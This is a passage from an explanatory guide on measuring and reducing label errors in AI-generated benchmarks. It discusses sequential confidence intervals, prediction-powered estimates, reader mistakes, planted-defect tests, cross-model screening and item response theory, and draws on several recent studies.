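| CleanCoNLL (names in text) | 281 | 293 | 435 | 119 |

Most of the gain over the older sequence comes from the new intervals. Choosing groups saved another 26 percent of the readings on the wildlife records but only 4 percent on CleanCoNLL, because it helps only when some groups are much more uncertain than others. On the last two datasets, intervals that allow stopping at any time required about twice as many readings as an ordinary interval. This comparison favors the ordinary interval, because Lin and colleagues calculated its sample size from the true variance, which a real auditor doesn't know.

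They also tried a statistical model without the guarantee. When it chose the groups, it needed a median of 250 readings to estimate a measure of species diversity in the wildlife data. Its interval contained the true value when it stopped in 96 of 100 runs, but at every check in only 71.

For a reject-only screen, a builder could run one sequence on the accepted items and another on the rejected ones, each at 97.5 percent confidence, and put both intervals into the identity. Lin and colleagues did not test this use. Their guarantee also assumes that the experts' labels are true, that the builder lists the permitted labels in advance, and that the random selection stays intact.

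### Letting a model do some of the reading

If the screen's error rates are already known, its rejection rate r reveals the pool's error rate without further reading. Since r = se + f(1 − e),

e = (r − f) / (s − f)

For the parcels, (13.2 − 10) / (50 − 10) gives the correct answer, 8 percent. But the answer would be 10.2 percent if f were 9 percent instead of 10, and 5.6 percent if f were 11. People therefore have to measure s and f precisely, which may take more work than the formula saves.

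*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compared the two uses of human readings, which are checking a sample directly and calibrating a judge model that then checks everything. The study measured the accuracy of models' answers, but the same mathematics applies to the accuracy of labels. Eight models judged each other's answers, which gave 56 pairs of judge and judged model. Calibrating the judge needed fewer human labels than direct checking for only six pairs on MMLU-Pro, which has text questions, and for none on MMMU-Pro, which adds images.

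As with screens, high agreement did not make a judge useful. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84 percent of GPT-5.5's answers, yet calibrating it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. By the same formula, calibrating the parcel screen would take more than eight times as many readings as checking a random sample of the pool. This understates the work, because the formula leaves out the effort of finding enough wrong labels to calibrate on.

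Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence. Direct checking did well when they sampled each group in proportion to its size, with a typical error of 2.5 points from 200 human labels. Sampling equally from each group raised the error to 4.6 points, because most answers fell into one or two groups. This doesn't count against an even split between accepted and rejected items, which is meant to measure the difference between those two groups rather than the overall rate.

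A *prediction-powered* estimate uses a model's verdicts on every item without assuming that its error rates are known. It is a form of two-phase sampling, in which an easy measurement covers every item and a more laborious one covers a random sample. The estimate is the model's average over all items plus the average difference, readers minus model, in the sample. If each rejection counts as a prediction that the label is wrong, the parcel screen's predicted error rate is 13.2 percent. In a random sample, readers would find that 9.2 percent of all items were rejected despite correct labels and 4 percent were accepted despite wrong ones. The correction is 4 − 9.2 = −5.2 points, which gives an estimate of 8 percent.

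The correction removes the bias but does not always reduce the number of readings needed. With the parcel screen's verdicts at full weight, the estimate would need about three-quarters more readings than a plain random sample for the same precision, because the screen's many false rejections add noise. With the best weight, it would need about 10 percent fewer. Sampling accepted and rejected items separately, in proportion to their numbers, already gives that 10 percent reduction. A larger reduction would require a better predictor, such as a stronger model that estimates how likely each label is to be wrong.

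Farahat's simulations are consistent with this. When the job-posting labels were weak and the sample was proportional, the corrected estimate of the pay gap for remote jobs was no more precise than an estimate from the audit alone. After a simple rule about the posting's location raised the share of remote postings found from 45 to 72 percent, combining the labels with the audit gave about the same precision as an audit 1.8 times the size. In both cases, the number of human readings limited how much the uncertainty could be reduced by having the model label more postings.

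In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, Xu and Sun (2026) note that gains from such methods are often small in practice, even with well-chosen weights. One reason is that a model may predict well for some items and badly for others, and the bad predictions can cancel the gain from the good ones. They propose using predictions only where they are informative. For example, a builder might use the screen's verdicts on plain delays and rely on readers alone for split deliveries.

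### When the readers are wrong

All these methods compare labels with the readers' judgement, which can also be wrong. Farahat's two readers, a person and a language model, agreed on only 67 to 73 percent of postings before their disagreements were resolved. Most disagreements were about definitions, such as whether a job with some days at home counts as remote, and one written rule resolved them.

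Using a language model as the second reader saves work, but it may repeat the screen's mistakes, which the audit is meant to find. Farahat had the person check 38 randomly chosen postings that the model reader had called on-site or uninformative, and the person overturned none of the calls that mattered. By the rule of three, up to 8 percent of such calls could still be wrong.

Ambiguous items should be counted separately. Suppose readers find two defensible labels for 15 of the 300 accepted parcels and 45 of the 300 rejected ones, in addition to the plainly wrong labels. If these items count as correctly labelled, the residual error is 4.6 percent, a reduction of 3.4 points. If they count as errors, it is 9.6 percent, a reduction of 4.7 points. A builder should publish both versions. Farahat did this for postings with no information about where the work takes place, and the two estimates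 of the pay gap were nearly identical.

Plain mistakes by readers distort the two results differently. Suppose readers fault a correct label with probability a and overlook a wrong one with probability b. The error rate they report in a group is then

e(1 − b) + (1 − e)a

If a and b are the same for accepted and rejected items, substituting this expression into the identity shows that the measured fall is the true fall multiplied by (1 − a − b). With a at 3 percent and b at 20 percent, readers of the parcel sample would report a residual error of 6.5 percent instead of 4.6 percent and a fall of 2.6 points instead of 3.4, which would make both the benchmark and the screen look worse than they are.

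Such mistakes can hide a small effect. A weaker screen might reject equally many parcels but lower the error rate only from 8 to 7.2 percent. With perfect readers, 300 readings per group would show a fall of 0.8 points, give or take 0.64. With the fallible readers, the measured fall would be 0.62 points, give or take 0.66, which is compatible with no effect.

A screen can also appear to reduce label error when it doesn't, if readers make more mistakes on rejected items. This could realistically happen, because the supported sentence pairs that Tang and Qu's human judges flagged were also harder for models, so people and screens may make mistakes on similar items. Suppose a screen rejects 13.2 percent of the parcels at random, and readers wrongly fault 3 percent of the correct labels among accepted items but 10 percent among rejected ones. Even if readers catch every wrong label, the screen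 will seem to lower the error rate by 0.85 points, give or take 0.73, although it has no real effect. Hiding the verdict from readers removes one cause of such a difference, but it doesn't make the rejected items easier to judge.

Having different people read the accepted and rejected items can have the same result. In medicine this is called *differential verification*, and according to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, the bias it causes can go in either direction. The same people should therefore read both groups, with the items in mixed order.

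A builder who knows a and b can correct the reported rate by subtracting a and dividing by (1 − a − b). The division also widens the margin, by 30 percent in the parcel example. To estimate a and b, the builder needs a set of items whose correct labels experts have determined more carefully than the audit allows. Choi and colleagues show that the uncertainty in those estimates carries over into the corrected rate, however many items the audit covers. With only one reading per item, the builder can't separate the readers' mistakes from the generator's.

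## Checks with planted defects, second models and model responses

When a builder changes the screen's model or prompt, the old audit no longer applies, and doing another 600 readings is a lot of work. Builders can learn part of what an audit measures by testing the screen on items with known faults, asking a second model, or comparing many models' answers to each item. These checks need few new human labels, but none of them measures the share of released labels that are wrong.

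### Planting defects in good items

After the parcel audit, the builder has several hundred messages that people have confirmed as good. The builder can copy some of them, plant a known defect in each copy, mix the copies with undamaged messages and run the screen on the whole set. A separate list records which copy has which defect, so code can count the rejections for each kind of defect and keep the defective copies out of the release.

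Suppose the builder does this with 250 messages from the version of the benchmark that describes delays in words.

| Change to the message | Messages | Rejected | Rate (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 10% (6–17%) |
| Label flipped | 50 | 45 | 90% (79–96%) |
| "I am still waiting for it" added | 50 | 20 | 40% (28–54%) |
| "Postponed" replaced with "brought forward", label kept | 50 | 5 | 10% (4–21%) |

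The first row estimates f, the share of good items that the screen rejects. The other rows give a catch rate for each kind of defect, which is meaningful only when compared with the first row. The screen rejects messages with the misused phrase no more often than undamaged ones, so there is no sign that it detects that fault.

The builder has to weight these rates by how often the generator makes each mistake to combine them into s. With the earlier mix of 600 wrong labels from the misused phrase and 200 from random slips, and using the rate for flipped labels as the rate for slips, s is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 90, or 30 percent. A builder who planted only flipped labels would put s at 90 percent and expect a residual error of 1 percent instead of 6.3 percent. Someone has to read the generator's own errors to find out that it misuses the phrase and how often.

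The undamaged messages should represent the whole pool. If they all came from items the screen had already accepted, a screen that always repeats its verdicts would accept them again, and f would appear to be zero.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSynth*, ran a test of this kind on a model that judges whether an AI agent has completed a computer task. They copied runs that people had confirmed as successful and altered the copies. Some became near misses, with a small change that defeats the goal, such as saving a file under an almost correct name or in a similar-looking folder. Others differed only in irrelevant details, such as the size of a window. The model accepted 12 percent of the near misses and 94 percent of the harmless variants, so s was 88 percent and f was 6 percent. The paper does not give the number of variants. The model also agreed with human judgement on 88 percent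 of a separate sample of 100 ordinary cases, but that figure combines both kinds of mistake, so we can't tell whether real failures were harder to catch than planted ones.

Controls can also help to improve a screen. In *MindForge*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) turn open-source command-line programs into exercises for coding agents. A language model first reads each program's files and accepts or rejects the program by a list of rules. They tested this model on programs they knew to be suitable and on clearly unsuitable ones, such as tools that need special hardware. The model rejected the unsuitable programs as intended and accepted almost all of the suitable ones, and the few failures came from badly formatted replies. The false rejections they found along the way led them to rewrite several rules. One new rule stops the model from rejecting a program just because its documentation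 contains web addresses.

The paper gives no counts for these controls. Controls that have shaped the rules can't provide an independent measurement, so a builder should set some aside for a final test. Clear-cut controls are also a poor guide to borderline cases. The *MindForge* screen then removed about 1,000 of 2,235 candidate programs, and the paper reports no human check of a sample of them.

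### Why planted defects may be easier to spot

Any competent reader can see that a flipped label on a plain message is wrong. The generator's own wrong labels are more likely on messages that are hard to interpret, and a screen that resembles the generator may misread those messages in the same way. Editing can also leave traces, such as a sentence that doesn't fit the style of the rest.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. The researchers asked language models which words can have a given meaning. When the researchers supplied both correct words and deliberately chosen wrong ones, the larger models told them apart fairly well. The models were much less useful as filters for their own suggestions. When the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, filtered its own list, the share of correct words rose from 4.5 percent to only 9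 percent. The comparison is loose, because so few of the suggestions were right to begin with and the reference dictionary lacks some valid words.

Detection also depends on the kind of defect. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues took answer keys that listed every acceptable word, added two wrong words to some and deleted two correct words from others, then asked models to repair them. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters found 71 and 86 percent of the added words, but only 10 and 15 percent of the missing ones. Missing words are hard to find because nothing in the text shows that they are absent.

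The stronger GPT-5.1 seemed to do much better only when its results on flawless keys were ignored. It checked keys against a list of 15 words and a simple rule, such as "has at least eight letters", and found 94 percent of the added words and 64 percent of the missing ones. But it also proposed removing words from 64 percent of the flawless keys and adding words to 54 percent of them. Subtracting those rates leaves an advantage of 30 percentage points for added words and 9 points for missing ones, and the 9-point advantage is compatible with zero.

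### Testing with items known to be good

Chen and colleagues also had models write test suites (sets of automatic checks for a program) from a description of what the program should do. They ran the suites on 1,560 correct and 904 incorrect solutions to 164 programming problems. The suites typically rejected 94 to 98 percent of the incorrect solutions, so a check using only planted bugs would have made them look excellent. But they also rejected 58 to 92 percent of the correct solutions, depending on which model wrote the suite. A closer look at one model's suites found that 70 percent ran without trouble but specified a wrong output.

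One known-correct solution per problem was enough to expose most of the bad test suites. When the researchers discarded every suite that rejected that solution, the remaining suites rejected at most 5 percent of the other correct solutions. Only 5 to 39 percent of the suites passed this check, but many of the others could be repaired. For one model, replacing each wrong expected output with the known-correct solution's output raised the usable share from 21 to 69 percent. A benchmark builder can similarly run several versions of the screening prompt on known-good items and drop the versions that reject too many.

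A checker that accepts everything also passes such a test. A quarter of the surviving suites written by Mistral-7B, the weakest model, accepted every solution, right or wrong. A builder therefore needs both known-good and known-bad items.

The known-good items also have to be varied. The 1,560 correct solutions all came from two Qwen models. When the researchers switched to correct solutions from three other model families, false rejections by one Qwen model's surviving suites rose from 1 to 6 percent, and those by Mistral's repaired suites from 6 to 16 percent. The suites had apparently come to depend on incidental features of the solutions they were checked or repaired against. Likewise, if all the good parcel messages in a test describe plain delays, the builder will not find out that the screen rejects too many good messages about split deliveries.

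### Asking a second model family

Another inexpensive check is to repeat the screening with a model from a different company. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) did this for a set of deliberately ambiguous data-science tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 had edited existing tasks to make it unclear which quantity to predict or how the result would be scored. Models and people then reviewed each task against four criteria, such as whether the missing information would change what a competent solver does, and kept 112 of the 149 tasks.

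To find out whether these decisions depended on Claude, the researchers gave the same checklist to three models. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the final, human-reviewed decision to keep or reject in 85 percent of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 81 percent and GPT-5.4 in 80 percent. The small differences suggest that the choice of model family mattered little. The agreement rates are weaker evidence that the decisions were right, because a model that kept every task would have agreed 75 percent of the time if the comparison covered all 149 tasks. Stoisser and colleagues add that the check doesn't show whether another model would have produced similar tasks.

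When two screens give opposite verdicts on an item, one of them must be wrong, so if they disagree on 12 percent of the items, their error rates must add up to at least 12 percent. Agreement doesn't put an upper limit on their error rates, because both screens may make the same mistakes. High agreement therefore shows only that the verdicts are stable when the model changes.

In a later step of *Ambig-DS*, a Claude model classified each agent run five times by how the agent had handled the task. The five answers agreed with a kappa of 0.78, and Claude's majority answer agreed with GPT-5.4's with a kappa of 0.74. A person who reviewed Claude's majority answers still changed 5.9 percent of them.

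Low agreement between two screens is a sign that the choice of model shapes the benchmark. *DRBENCHER*, for example, swapped its filter model and ended up with a different set of questions. The items on which the screens disagree are good ones to read first, but they can't replace a random sample, because mistakes that both screens make are among the items on which they agree.

### What many models' answers reveal

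Once many models have taken a benchmark, their answers can help identify suspect labels. *Item response theory*, a statistical method from the study of human exams, estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty from the same table of right and wrong answers. Here, an answer counts as right if it matches the label. On a sound item, stronger models should do better than weaker ones. If weak models match the label and strong ones don't, the label may be wrong.

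Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a version with four numbers for each item:

probability of matching the label = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, so the probability moves from c for very weak models to d for very strong ones. On a correctly labelled item with two options, c is about 50 percent, because weak models guess, and d is close to 100 percent. If the label is wrong, weak models still match it about half the time but strong models almost never do, so the curve falls towards zero as ability increases.

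The method first estimates the models' abilities from items that behave normally. It then fits each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. If the falling curve explains the answers better than the rising one, the method flags the item and ranks it by the size of the difference.

Land and Bikel applied this to the answers of 114 models on about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks and flagged 874 of the items. Of those, 81 percent were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3 percent of the unflagged items. Among the 200 strongest flags, excluding items without a clear answer, 95 percent were mislabelled. But 3 percent of some 18,300 unflagged items is about 550, so the method flagged only a little over half of the flawed items.

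These figures also depend on GPT-5.4. Nobody could read all the items, so the researchers had it weigh the judgements of several strong models to decide which labels were wrong. The 95 percent therefore partly measures how well strong models agree with one another. Taking GPT-5.4 out of the panel of 114 barely changed the ranking, but doing so does not remove biases that strong models share.

The flags were most common where a mechanical rule had set the label. In one part of RM-Bench, a test of models that judge answers, 32 percent of the items were flagged, compared with under 1 percent in a set of school mathematics questions. The RM-Bench items pair a GPT-4o response with a copy to which a model has added factual errors, and the label always favours the original. But in the hard version the original is short and the faulty copy is detailed, so a reader could reasonably prefer the copy.

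The method gets no information from an item that every model answers the same way. Land and Bikel set aside 1,685 such items before fitting. If all the models share the generator's mistake, they will all agree with the wrong label, and the method will not flag the item.

The method also needs a large panel. With all 114 models, 98 percent of the 100 strongest flags were wrong labels, compared with 85 percent with 15 models and 71 percent with seven. With the full panel, simply counting how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the label did almost as well. Of the top 200 items ranked by that count, 91.5 percent had wrong labels, compared with 95 percent for the method.

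Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, started from the simpler assumption that a model's average score adequately summarizes its ability. If so, models that get one item right should tend to get the others right, and an item that correlates negatively with the rest is suspect. The researchers ranked the items of nine benchmarks in this way, and experts read the 50 most suspicious in each. In the benchmark with the highest rate, 42 of the 50 (84 percent) had evident flaws.

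One flawed item, from a safety test, asked for an unflattering story about a "bird" who runs a technology company, where "bird" is British and Australian slang for a woman. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds got better safety scores than models that understood it.

Earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions from the mathematics benchmark GSM8K as invalid. No single statistic found all 88, but reading the questions that the statistics flagged turned up 16 more invalid ones that the reviewers had missed. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. They could take the models' answers from a public leaderboard, but the builder of a new benchmark would have to run all those models first.

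### Why a flag should lead to reading

A difficult item with a correct label can produce the same pattern as a wrong label when weak models sometimes guess correctly and strong models all choose the same plausible wrong answer. Land and Bikel therefore describe the flagged items as "a review queue and not a relabeling". By GPT-5.4's verdicts, about 170 of their 874 flagged items had sound labels, so deleting every flagged item would remove those as well.

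Reading also shows what kind of repair an item needs. Truong and colleagues inspected the first 100 GSM8K questions and found problems with about 30. In 93 percent of those cases the fault was in the scoring code, which for one question accepted "$7" but marked "$7.00" as wrong. The remedy is to correct the code, as it is with a faulty labelling rule.

### Automatic quality scores and usefulness

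Data that a model judge rates highly can still be of little use. Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility*, tested this with machine-written training examples in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba for two tasks, sorting news by topic and recognising sentiment. For each of the eight combinations of task and language, five selection methods each chose 64 examples from the same pool. A language model judged whether the labels were correct, and the researchers trained a small classifier on each selection together with 64 human-labelled examples.

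| Selection method | Labels judged correct | Classifier's score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest filter | 90.4% | 0.163 |
| Highest judged quality | 89.0% | 0.202 |
| First 64 examples, no filter | 76.7% | 0.167 |

The judge accepted the most labels from the strictest filter, but the classifier trained on the examples that filter kept did no better than one trained on unfiltered examples. Within the eight combinations, the rank correlation between judged label correctness and the classifier's score averaged 0.04 and was positive in four and negative in four.

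This is weak evidence about selection methods in general. Ha Xuan and colleagues ran each combination once, used a single judge and had no person check the labels. The classifiers also performed poorly, and in three of the eight combinations most of them scored almost the same. Excluding those three raised the correlation between the methods' average scores from 0.10 to 0.50, but five methods are too few for either figure to be reliable.

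The result applies only partly to test items. Wrong labels do more harm in a benchmark than in training data, so correct labels matter in a test even if they do not predict how useful the items would be for training. The doubt about the judge's score does apply to benchmarks, because a screened test in which a model accepts 90 percent of the labels may still have lost its unusual cases or contain errors that the judge also makes. A builder could check for these problems by comparing models' scores on the screened set with their scores on a random sample of the original pool whose labels people have checked.
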